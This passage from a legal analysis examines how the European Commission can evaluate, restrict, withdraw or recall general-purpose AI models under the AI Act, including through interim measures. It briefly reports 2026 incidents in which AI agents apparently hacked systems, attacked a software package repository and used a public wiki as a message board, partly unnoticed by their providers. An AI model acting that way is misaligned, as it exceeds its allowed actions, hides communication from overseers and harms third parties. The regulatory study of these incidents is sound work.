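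The law sets no time limit for an evaluation. Its length depends on how long it takes to consult the Board and appoint experts, how well the provider cooperates, and how many tests are run. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk, but it is disputed whether one is also required before a withdrawal.

### The Commission's response to the 2026 incidents

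The European Commission says that the AI Office had been receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

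The first formal requests probably went out on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and it cannot be the date of the first requests because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received them.

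Some questions were about safety and security, including tests by outside experts and monitoring models on the market. Others were about copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

The incidents continued to come to light in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the following sequence, partly from news agencies:

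- On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.
- On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about this.
- By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.
- On 11 September, researchers described an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. On the same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

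Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks before confirming it. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported in time. It is also uncertain whether using a wiki as a message board was serious enough to trigger the duty to report.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on losses of control, on whether developers can still monitor what their models do, and on AI systems that help to improve AI. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the meeting.

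On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, which relayed the report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Punto Informatico said that the requests followed the panel's advice, which would place them after 9 October. However, they may have been the August requests, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said they covered the same subjects of security, external evaluation and monitoring.

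Virkkunen's later account supports this reading. She told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had questioned all the main AI companies in August and had received all their answers. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Citing Rapporteur, Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

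ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission asked new questions because it still lacked an overall picture after receiving the companies' incident reports and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, stricter reporting deadlines would not have helped in those cases, because a provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

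About 14 weeks passed between the first official comments on the incidents and the questions of 6 November. Under Article 91, the AI Office could have asked as early as 3 August, the first working day it had that power, how many incidents there had been. It may have expected the voluntary disclosures to be enough, or wanted to analyse the answers to its general questions first.

Virkkunen said that investigations were also possible, but announced none. On 24 November, Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information from the companies. By then the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a request for measures under Article 93. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

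### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, the whole AI Office employed around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Not all of them supervise models, since the AI Office also works on AI systems, guidelines and support for European companies. Pour Demain recommended 160 staff for general-purpose models alone.

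After the August requests, the AI Office had answers from more than 30 companies to analyse. If the evaluation unit had analysed them alone, it would have had about one person per company. Evaluating two or three advanced models during an emergency would leave the unit little time for anything else. Brando Benifei, the lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told the news agency AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks.

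The scientific panel adds expertise that the unit may lack, for example in cyberattacks, measuring computing power and testing what models can do. Its members, who serve renewable terms of 24 months, would be most useful for planning tests and interpreting results. An evaluation that needs several people to work full-time for weeks would be harder to organise around their other jobs.

ENISA can help with testing, but it specialises in cybersecurity. It is a more natural choice for testing whether a model can break into a company's network than for assessing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

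Its access to Mythos also took a long time to arrange. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes talks, held before the Commission could demand access, in which Anthropic proved harder to deal with than OpenAI. According to The New Indian Express, US export control orders contributed to a months-long delay, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. The powers in Article 92 would not necessarily solve it. If the US government prohibited a company from giving foreign authorities access to a model, the company would have to choose between breaking US law and risking a fine in the EU.

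The signatories of the open letter were also concerned that the EU relies heavily on what providers say about their own models. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. Otherwise, in an emergency, the Commission would have to judge whether a model is safe largely on the word of the company that wants to keep selling it.

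## Requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93

Once the Commission has evidence of a problem, it can ask the provider to change the model or stop supplying it. The current version of Article 93, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to take steps to comply with certain duties (clause (a)), to mitigate a systemic risk (clause (b)), or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (clause (c)). It can make any of these requests before it opens proceedings for a fine, and Article 93 does not require it to consult the AI Board.

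### Compliance with the basic duties

Under clause (a), the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training content, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. For example, if a Californian provider has no representative, the Commission can ask it to appoint one by a certain date.

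The clause does not mention Article 55, whose duties on systemic risk matter most in an emergency. The omission may be deliberate, because clause (b) deals with systemic risk separately and requires technical evidence. Under *Recital 164*, requests for measures should help to enforce the obligations of model providers in general. The Commission could cite this to argue that the clause also covers Article 55, but a recital cannot extend the clause beyond the two articles it lists.

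Other powers fill most of the gap. If a provider has not reported a serious incident six weeks after learning of it, the Commission cannot use clause (a) to request the report, but it can ask for the same facts under Article 91 and fine the provider for breaching Article 55. If a provider has never tested whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, the AI Office can run the tests itself and then request mitigation. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures if a provider appears to have infringed any provision of the Act.

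### Mitigation of a systemic risk

The Commission can request mitigation under clause (b) only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The word "concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove that the model has caused harm, while "substantiated" suggests that it must have results to support the concern. If testers got a model to break into a replica of a hospital network in 30 out of 100 attempts, that would probably be enough, but a single success that nobody could repeat probably would not be.

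The Commission must also have carried out the evaluation under Article 92. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra could not justify a mitigation request on their own unless they formed part of such an evaluation. The same applies to tests by the provider and by foreign institutes. To save time, the AI Office could carry out a short evaluation that repeats only the tests with the most worrying results.

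Clause (b) does not specify how precise the request must be. The Commission could request a particular measure, such as a filter that blocks certain questions, or a result, such as the model no longer completing the attack. Requesting a result is often more practical, because the provider usually knows better than the Commission how to change its model. The AI Office can then check compliance by running the same test again.

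### Whether a withdrawal requires an evaluation

Clause (c) sets no condition of its own, so only the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate" applies. On one reading, the Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall whenever it can show that the measure meets that requirement. On a narrower reading, it can do so only as a last step, after an evaluation. In an emergency, the narrower reading could delay the request by weeks.

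The wording supports the wider reading. The legislators attached an evaluation requirement to clause (b) but not to clause (c), which refers to "the model" without specifying models with systemic risk. If the condition in clause (b) also applied to clause (c), the Commission could never take an ordinary general-purpose model off the market, even if the provider had ignored requests about its copyright policy for a year. A provider could also delay a withdrawal by refusing to give evaluators access. It would risk a fine, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

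The structure of Article 93 supports the narrower reading. The measures become more severe from clause (a) to clause (c), and it would be odd if the Commission needed test results to request a better filter but not to request a model's withdrawal. The clauses also overlap. Switching off a model's ability to run code both mitigates a risk and restricts supply. Under the broader reading, the Commission could therefore avoid the condition in clause (b) by calling the measure a restriction.

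Recital 164 leaves the question open. It mentions evaluations before requests for measures, which is consistent with a sequence, but presents them as separate tools. It also links mitigation to systemic risks that have already been identified, then lists restriction, withdrawal and recall without repeating that condition.

The EU principle of proportionality limits the Commission on either reading. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, and the Commission must choose the mildest measure that would work equally well. The measure's harm must not be out of proportion to its benefit. A withdrawal therefore needs strong evidence, though not necessarily from an evaluation. If a provider itself reports that attackers are using its model to shut down power stations and that it cannot stop them, an evaluation would add little. If the only evidence is a handful of press reports that the provider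 disputes, a withdrawal without an evaluation would probably be disproportionate.

The wider reading is more convincing, because proportionality already prevents most of the abuses the narrower reading is meant to stop. The Commission's legal position is strongest when it limits who can obtain the model or which versions are on sale. If it asks for a change in how the model works, a court might treat the request as mitigation and ask for the evaluation that mitigation requires.

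#### Whether the provider must have broken a rule

Recital 164 describes requests for measures as a way of enforcing obligations, so a provider could argue that the Commission can request a withdrawal only if the provider has breached one. But clause (c) does not mention a breach, and clause (b) depends on a risk, which can exist even if the provider has complied with the Act.

This question is especially important for older models still in the transition period. The Commission cannot use clause (a) against their providers yet, because there is no breach to correct. It could still request mitigation after an evaluation, or a restriction under the wider reading of clause (c). The provider would object that this takes away the transition period. The Commission could answer that the period gives providers time to meet their duties but does not entitle them to keep selling a model that is causing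 serious harm.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, but it does not have to and can skip this step if there is no time. Cornelißen writes that such a dialogue generally comes before an order under Article 93, which may turn out to be the practice.

The AI Office's informal talks with providers are separate from this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. This is the Commission's policy, not a condition in the Act.

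The Commission can make a provider's commitments binding by decision only if the provider offers them during a structured dialogue. Article 93(3) would not apply to the same promises made in an informal call, so the AI Office should tell the provider in writing when informal talks become a structured dialogue.

Article 93(3) is also limited to models with systemic risk, and to commitments to mitigate such a risk at EU level, so a provider could not use it to settle a dispute about copyright. But the paragraph does not require an evaluation, so if the provider cooperates, the Commission can make mitigation binding before anyone has tested the model. For example, a provider might offer to stop its model from running code for new customers and to check the identity of all existing customers within two weeks. The Commission could make both promises binding by adopting a decision.

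In return, the Commission may declare that there are no further grounds for action. If it makes this declaration too early, it may find it harder to act when the commitments turn out to be inadequate. Article 6 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows it to reopen proceedings that it has closed, including when:

- the provider has not kept its commitments
- the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
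- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly

This rule concerns proceedings for a fine. If the Commission accepts commitments before opening such proceedings, it has none to reopen. It should therefore state in the decision when it may act again, and set a date for reviewing the commitments.

Article 6 also refers to measures "requested pursuant to Article 93(3)". This is probably a drafting error, because Article 93(3) deals with commitments and the power to request measures is in Article 93(1).

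It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a provider offers a commitment voluntarily. The Digital Services Act expressly allows fines for breaching binding commitments. The Commission could avoid the problem by requesting the promised measure under Article 93(1) once the provider breaks the commitment, provided that it meets the conditions for such a request. It could then clearly fine the provider for failing to comply with the request.

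A provider gains little by prolonging a structured dialogue, because the invitation to it restarts the five-year limitation period for fines. Even with restarts, the total period normally cannot exceed ten years.

### Why a request is binding

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 risks the same fine as one that ignores an information request, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

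Article 93 does not specify the legal form of a request. It requires a formal decision only for commitments, so a provider might claim that a request is a recommendation, which is not binding under the EU treaties. This argument is weak, because the EU courts judge an act by its legal effects, not its name, and a provider can be fined for ignoring a request but not for ignoring a recommendation. The Commission can avoid the dispute by adopting the request as a formal decision that describes the measure, sets a deadline and mentions the possible fine.

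The Commission still depends on the provider to carry out the measure. It has no access to the provider's servers and cannot switch the model off itself.

### The provider's right to be heard

The AI Act borrows its hearing rules from general EU product law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page reproduces the provision that makes Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 apply to model providers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) was written for national authorities that check products such as toys and electrical appliances. Applied to a model, it requires the Commission to:

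- state the exact grounds for the measure
- send the measure to the provider without delay
- tell the provider how it can challenge the measure, and by when
- give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before adopting the measure

Ten working days is a minimum, so the Commission can allow more time in a complicated case. If the Commission asks for comments on a Monday and there are no public holidays, the provider has until the end of the Monday two weeks later. The Commission can adopt the request the next day.

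The provider cannot comment on the grounds without knowing them, so the Commission should set out which model and version it means, what it believes the model did and which measure it intends to request. A letter saying only that the Commission is considering measures because of recent incidents would not be enough.

#### The exception for urgent cases

The Commission can act without hearing the provider first if the urgency makes a hearing impossible. The urgency must relate to health, safety or another public interest that the legislation protects. The Commission must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 18 does not define "promptly" in days.

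This exception would cover a model that is helping attackers disable hospital networks. The Commission would find it harder to invoke for a risk it has known about for months. If it had requested a withdrawal without a hearing in November 2026, based only on the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could have asked why it could not wait another ten working days. New facts, such as another attack, would have strengthened the Commission's case.

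Article 18 does not mention a shortened hearing. If the Commission can wait two days but not ten, it could give the provider 48 hours to comment and rely on the exception for the rest of the period. A provider can often point out a serious mistake in that time, for example that a different model caused the harm. The Commission should still offer a full hearing afterwards, because 48 hours is less than the normal minimum.

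#### The 21-day period for fines

When the Commission is considering a fine, the Implementing Regulation gives providers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. This rule applies only to fines, so the Commission does not have to wait 21 days before requesting a restriction or withdrawal.

The same regulation gives providers access to the Commission's file only after they have received preliminary findings. A provider facing a request under Article 93 therefore cannot rely on those rules to see the evidence. It could invoke the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission would reduce the risk of a dispute over access if it sent the provider the main test results together with the grounds for the request.

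### How the Commission adopts a request

Recital 164 describes the AI Office as requesting measures from providers. The Act's references to the AI Office mean the European Commission, so the recital does not establish that the head of the AI Office can sign a recall. Who may decide for the Commission depends on its internal rules, set out in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024).

In principle, the Commission decides as a College (all 27 Commissioners together). It can authorise a single Commissioner or a Director-General, the senior official in charge of a department, to act on its behalf, but only for "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature". Standard information requests could fit this description, but withdrawing a leading AI model would not, because it would affect thousands of businesses and relations with other countries. The Commission keeps its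 registers of such authorisations on its intranet, so outsiders cannot easily check which powers it has delegated under the AI Act.

#### Consulting other departments

Before the College receives a draft, the responsible department must consult the other departments concerned. These include the Legal Service, which checks that the draft is lawful, and the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work. They normally have at least ten working days to reply, and silence counts as agreement.

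In exceptional and urgent cases, the Secretariat-General can allow a fast-track consultation, either at a meeting or in writing. This normally lasts at least 48 hours, but the Secretariat-General can shorten it further. The responsible Commissioner must approve a politically sensitive draft before the consultation begins.

#### Meetings and written procedures

The College can adopt the request at a meeting or in writing. It normally meets once a week, and Commissioners must ask to add an agenda item at least nine working days ahead. The President can accept a late item or call an extraordinary meeting at any time. In exceptional circumstances, Commissioners can take part remotely. A decision needs the support of a majority of all Commissioners, which is 14 if all 27 posts are filled.

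In a written procedure, the Commissioners receive the draft and a deadline. The College adopts the act when the deadline expires, unless someone stops the procedure. The Commissioners normally have at least five working days. The President can authorise an expedited procedure of three working days, or an urgent procedure of less than three, for which the rules set no minimum. The responsible Commissioner must justify the urgency and cannot use it to make up for an administrative delay.

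| Step | Normal time | Urgent time |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation of other departments | At least 10 working days | 48 hours, or less if the Secretariat-General allows it |
| Adoption at a meeting | Weekly meeting, with a request for an agenda item at least 9 working days ahead | Extraordinary meeting whenever the President calls one |
| Adoption in writing | At least 5 working days | 3 working days, or less if the President authorises an urgent procedure |

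An urgent written procedure can be the fastest way to adopt a request, but any Commissioner can suspend it by giving reasons. A single Commissioner who fears a trade dispute with the United States, for example, could delay the decision. At a meeting, that Commissioner could block the request only by persuading enough colleagues to prevent a majority. If the President expects opposition, an extraordinary meeting may therefore be quicker.

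The College can also agree on the substance of a measure at a meeting and authorise one Commissioner to complete it, with the President's agreement. This could save time if only a translation is missing. If the provider's comments showed that the Commission should request a different measure, the College would have to decide again.

Before adopting the request, the Commission needs a version in the language it will use to notify the provider. English should normally be enough for a US company, while Mistral AI in France would be entitled to French. A long technical text can take time to translate, so a short one with the evidence in annexes would be better in an emergency.

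### Choosing a measure

To compare the options, suppose criminals are using the developer's model from the earlier example to break into company networks. They access the model through the API, and it finds weaknesses in a network and runs the programs that exploit them.

A structured dialogue makes sense if the developer accepts that there is a problem and knows how to solve it. The developer could block the criminals' accounts the same day, and a commitment could oblige it to check new customers' identities. Dialogue is a poor choice if the developer disputes the facts or keeps asking for more time. The AI Office can limit the delay by setting an end date and consulting the other Commission departments on a draft request while the dialogue continues.

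Mitigation is useful when the developer and the AI Office disagree about the model itself. The developer may say that a new filter prevents the attacks, while the AI Office's tests show that it does not. The Commission can then request a filter that passes those tests. The hospitals would keep access to the medical software company's tool, but the criminals could continue their attacks while the AI Office tests the model and the developer improves the filter.

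A partial restriction, such as switching off the model's ability to run code, could reduce the harm sooner. The AI Office could easily verify this, since any customer can see whether the API still runs code. But the criminals might copy the programs the model writes and run them on their own computers. If the main danger is the model's knowledge of network weaknesses, switching off code execution will not help much.

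A full withdrawal is justified only if milder measures have failed or would clearly fail. If the request also covered existing customers, the hospitals would lose their tool. The Commission could give the hospitals time to switch to another model, or exempt them if the developer can keep their access separate and secure.

Cornelißen advises companies to build products that can switch models easily, and to consider a second provider or a model on their own servers. He cites the US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. A withdrawal would cause less disruption if more companies followed this advice.

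The Commission can also use several measures in turn. It could request a partial restriction for 30 days, evaluate the model in that time, and then lift the restriction, replace it with mitigation or request a withdrawal. This approach lets the Commission act before it knows the full cause, and a temporary measure is easier to justify as proportionate than an indefinite one.

Politics may also influence the choice. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Tech Policy Press reports. Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. However, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If the Commission relied only on talks during that period, providers might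 conclude they could safely wait for a formal request before making costly changes.

### The statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, at the Commission's daily press briefing, a journalist asked spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to AFP, which Cornelißen quotes, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and require mitigation, and could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in "extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

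The words "extreme cases" do not appear in Article 93. They describe how the Commission intends to use its power and do not prevent it from requesting a small restriction in a less serious case. A provider facing a full withdrawal could still quote them and ask what makes its case extreme. Regnier also mentioned evaluation and mitigation before recall, but did not say the Commission must follow this order.

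According to the German news site heise, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. The Commission would need to know this before requesting a restriction.

As of 24 November 2026, the Commission had not announced any request under Article 93. The article does not require it to publish its requests, so it could have made one confidentially, but a recall of a widely used model would be almost impossible to keep secret.

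## Ordering interim measures before an infringement is established

The European Commission must normally give a provider 10 working days to comment before it requests a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93. In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets it order interim measures against a model provider before it has established that the provider broke the law. These measures can go as far as keeping the model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

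The clause is one sentence long, and the technology industry disputes that the Commission had the power to adopt it. An official who relies on it should check its conditions carefully and expect a court challenge.

### The conditions

Interim measures require urgency. Article 5(3) does not define it, but competition law, where the Commission can also order interim measures, gives some guidance. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* (2026) points out that in competition cases the harm need not be immediate and can build up gradually. This makes sense there because an ordinary investigation lasts years. For models, the Commission can request a withdrawal within weeks, so if the expected damage is three months away, the provider could argue that there is enough time for a request under Article 93.

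Interim measures also require a risk of serious damage. The Commission does not have to prove that damage has already occurred, and past damage is not enough if it cannot recur. If a provider has deleted the only version of a model that attacked a hospital, an order against that version would serve no purpose. Competition law also requires the damage to be irreparable, but Article 5(3) does not, so a week-long failure of a payment system might qualify even if every customer later gets their money back.

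The damage must concern health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. Article 1 also mentions fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A cyberattack on a hospital clearly qualifies, but a competitor's lost sales do not. The exact wording, "serious damage to health, safety requirements", is odd because requirements cannot be damaged. The Commission probably adapted it from the similarly worded rule in Regulation 2019/1020 that lets authorities skip a hearing in urgent cases.

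Finally, the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have done so. In competition cases, the EU courts do not expect the same certainty as for a final decision, and the infringement does not have to be obvious.

Suppose criminals are using a model with systemic risk to attack hospital networks, and the provider's records contain no tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The missing tests could support a prima facie finding of a breach of Article 55 on the day the Commission receives the records. If the provider later showed that it had run the tests and kept the results elsewhere, the Commission would have to reconsider any interim measures based on that finding.

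Article 5(3) does not expressly require the infringement to have caused the danger. If the provider in the example had tested its model properly but forgotten to publish a summary of its training content, the Commission could point to both an infringement and a serious risk. But publishing the summary would not stop the attacks, and a ban would be a severe response to that omission. A court would probably expect a closer connection between the infringement and the risk.

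### A dangerous model whose provider has broken no rule

Because of the last condition, Article 5(3) does not cover every dangerous model. Suppose a developer trained a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission has not designated the model. The developer has prepared the documentation, adopted a copyright policy and published the summary of its training content. Criminals then discover that the model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in the control systems of waterworks.

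The matter is urgent, and many people could fall ill. But the developer has done everything the Act requires, so the Commission cannot make a prima facie finding of an infringement.

The Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk, which would require the developer to comply with Article 55. But the Commission could not order an interim measure on this basis until the developer appeared to have breached one of its new duties. The better option would be to request a restriction under clause (c) of Article 93, which does not mention a breach.

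The same problem arises with older models still in the transition period, because a missing risk assessment is not yet an infringement.

An infringement is easier to find for newer models with systemic risk, because serious damage often suggests that the provider did too little to mitigate the risk. But Article 55 does not make providers responsible for every kind of harm. If a provider tested its model thoroughly, corrected the faults it found and reported the incident on time, an attack by an unforeseen method would not in itself show a breach. The Commission would need to say what the provider should have done differently.

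### What the clause leaves out

#### Duration and follow-up

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration and does not say whether the Commission can renew a measure. In competition law, an interim decision must apply for a specified period, and the Commission can renew it if necessary.

The clause also does not require the Commission to open proceedings after ordering an interim measure, so a ban could in theory remain in place for years without a main case. Proceedings would not solve this problem, because they end in either a fine or closure. To keep the model off the market permanently, the Commission would need to make a request under Article 93.

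A sensible order would have an end date, for example 60 days after its adoption. The Commission could use this time to evaluate the model, hear the provider and prepare a request.

#### The provider's right to be heard

Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing, but providers' hearing rights come from Article 94 of the AI Act, which an implementing regulation cannot override.

As with a request under Article 93, the Commission can therefore skip the hearing only if the urgency makes it impossible. A case can be urgent enough for an interim measure and still leave time for a short hearing.

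#### Measures after proceedings have opened

Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures only "before opening proceedings". Suppose the Commission opens proceedings on 1 March because a provider has not assessed the systemic risks of its model. On 10 March, the Commission learns that criminals are using the model to attack power stations. Read literally, Article 5(3) no longer allows it to order interim measures, even though the danger has grown.

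The Commission could not close the proceedings just to start again, because Article 6 provides for closure when there are no grounds for a fine. It could argue that the attacks point to a separate infringement, for which it has not yet opened proceedings. Requesting a restriction under Article 93 would be simpler, since nothing in the Act ends that power when proceedings open.

An existing measure probably remains in force once proceedings open, because nothing in the clause ends it, but this is also unclear. An official who expects to need an interim measure should still order it before proceedings open, and state in the decision that it continues afterwards.

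### Fines for disobeying an interim measure

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. It also covers failures to comply with information requests, measures requested under Article 93 and requests for access to a model, but it does not mention interim measures. Article 5(2) of the Implementing Regulation covers the enforcement powers in the Act, including Article 93, and Article 5(3) adds interim measures separately. This separation weakens the argument the Commission could make that an interim order is a type of measure under Article 93. Courts also expect penalties to have a clear legal basis, so they would probably not extend Article 101 to interim measures by analogy.

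A provider that ignores an order could still be fined for the suspected infringement if the Commission later proves it. If the provider kept selling the model after receiving the order, it would find it hard to deny that it had been at least negligent. But if the Commission cannot prove the infringement, the provider might pay nothing for ignoring the order.

Articles 10 and 11 of the Implementing Regulation also refer to "periodic penalty payments", which put pressure on a company for as long as it disobeys. Article 101 mentions these payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but does not empower the Commission to impose them.

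The rules in competition law are much clearer. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of Meta's average daily turnover.

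An interim decision under the AI Act is binding, even though the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it. If the Commission doubts that a provider will obey the decision, it should follow it with a request for the same measure under Article 93, so that it could fine the provider for ignoring the request.

### Whether the Commission could create this power

PPC Land (2026) reports that the draft regulation bore the date of 12 March 2026 and that the public could comment until 9 April. Among the critics was CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked the Commission to remove Article 5(3) for several reasons:

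- The AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020 allow interim measures only against AI systems, not against models.
- An implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law that it implements.
- The clause does not give providers a right to be heard.
- A measure against a model could disrupt many products that depend on it, and might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

If the Commission kept the clause, CCIA Europe wanted it to add a hearing and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

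The Commission did neither. The conditions in the adopted clause match those in the draft, as summarised in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. On other points, the Commission moved towards the association's position. For example, providers now have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, although the association had asked for four weeks. They can also submit objections to the experts who evaluate their models.

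The recitals do not mention interim measures, so they leave the association's objection unanswered. They record that the regulation is in accordance with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee, through which the member states scrutinise the Commission's implementing acts. That opinion shows that the clause had political support, but the committee cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not give it.

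The objection about disrupted products is weaker because it concerns how the Commission uses the power, not whether the power exists. The Commission could, for example, exempt hospitals or restrict only the dangerous function. Article 94 largely resolves the objection about hearings. The main dispute is therefore whether the AI Act allows the Commission to order interim measures against models.

#### The limits on implementing acts

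Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), EU legislation can empower the Commission to adopt implementing acts where uniform conditions are needed for implementing that legislation across the EU. The EU courts allow such acts to add detail to the legislation, but not to amend or supplement it.

The European Commission based the Implementing Regulation on two provisions of the AI Act. One of these, Article 92(6), concerns the arrangements for evaluating models and involving independent experts. It offers little support for an order to stop supplying a model, because such an order is not part of an evaluation.

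Article 101(6) is more promising. It covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission could argue that such arrangements include preventing harm while it prepares its case. But the clause allows interim measures only before those proceedings open. A ban on a model also does not seem to help the Commission impose a fine, since it can fine the provider whether or not the model stays on the market.

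A ban can cost a provider far more than the regulation's other provisions, such as hearing rules and deadlines, and it looks more like a new power than a procedural detail. CCIA Europe has the better argument on the wording of these provisions.

The Commission could reply that Article 5(3) merely describes a quick way to use Article 93, which already allows it to request a restriction or withdrawal. EU courts might accept this, since they generally prefer an interpretation that keeps a law valid. But Article 5(3) would then add little, because the Commission can skip the hearing under Article 93 in urgent cases anyway.

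#### The *Camera Care* order

The Commission's other defence is that its task of enforcing the Act implies a power to order interim measures. The leading authority is the Court of Justice's *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). In June 1979, Camera Care, a Belfast dealer, complained to the Commission that the camera maker Hasselblad had stopped supplying it, and asked the Commission to order Hasselblad to resume deliveries during the investigation. In August, Commission officials replied that they had no legal basis for such an order.

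Regulation 17, the competition regulation of the time, allowed the Commission to order companies to end an infringement but did not mention interim measures. Hasselblad argued that the Commission needed an express power to order them. The Court of Justice disagreed in its order of 17 January 1980, holding that the power to end an infringement included the power to take interim measures indispensable for exercising it effectively. Otherwise, a company's conduct could make the final decision useless before the Commission adopted it.

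The Court attached conditions to this implied power:

- The case must be urgent, and the measure must prevent serious and irreparable damage or a situation that is "intolerable for the public interest".
- The measure must be temporary, preserve the existing situation and go no further than necessary.
- The Commission must respect the essential safeguards for the companies concerned, including their right to be heard.
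- The companies must be able to challenge the measure in court.

The Commission relied on this order for more than 20 years. According to the European Union's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), EU legislation did not provide for the power to order interim measures until Regulation 1/2003, the current law on competition procedure, entered into force.

The reasoning could also apply to models. If a model causes a disaster while the Commission is still preparing its case, a later withdrawal would come too late. The Commission could therefore argue that Article 93 works properly only if the Commission can order provisional measures in the meantime.

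But interim measures are less indispensable under the AI Act than they were under Regulation 17. In 1980, the Commission could not order Hasselblad to end an infringement until it had established one. Article 93 of the AI Act does not clearly require an infringement before a withdrawal, and the Commission can skip the prior hearing in an emergency. The Digital Services Act also expressly empowers the Commission to order interim measures, which suggests that the legislators would have included the same power in the AI Act if they had wanted the Commission to have it.

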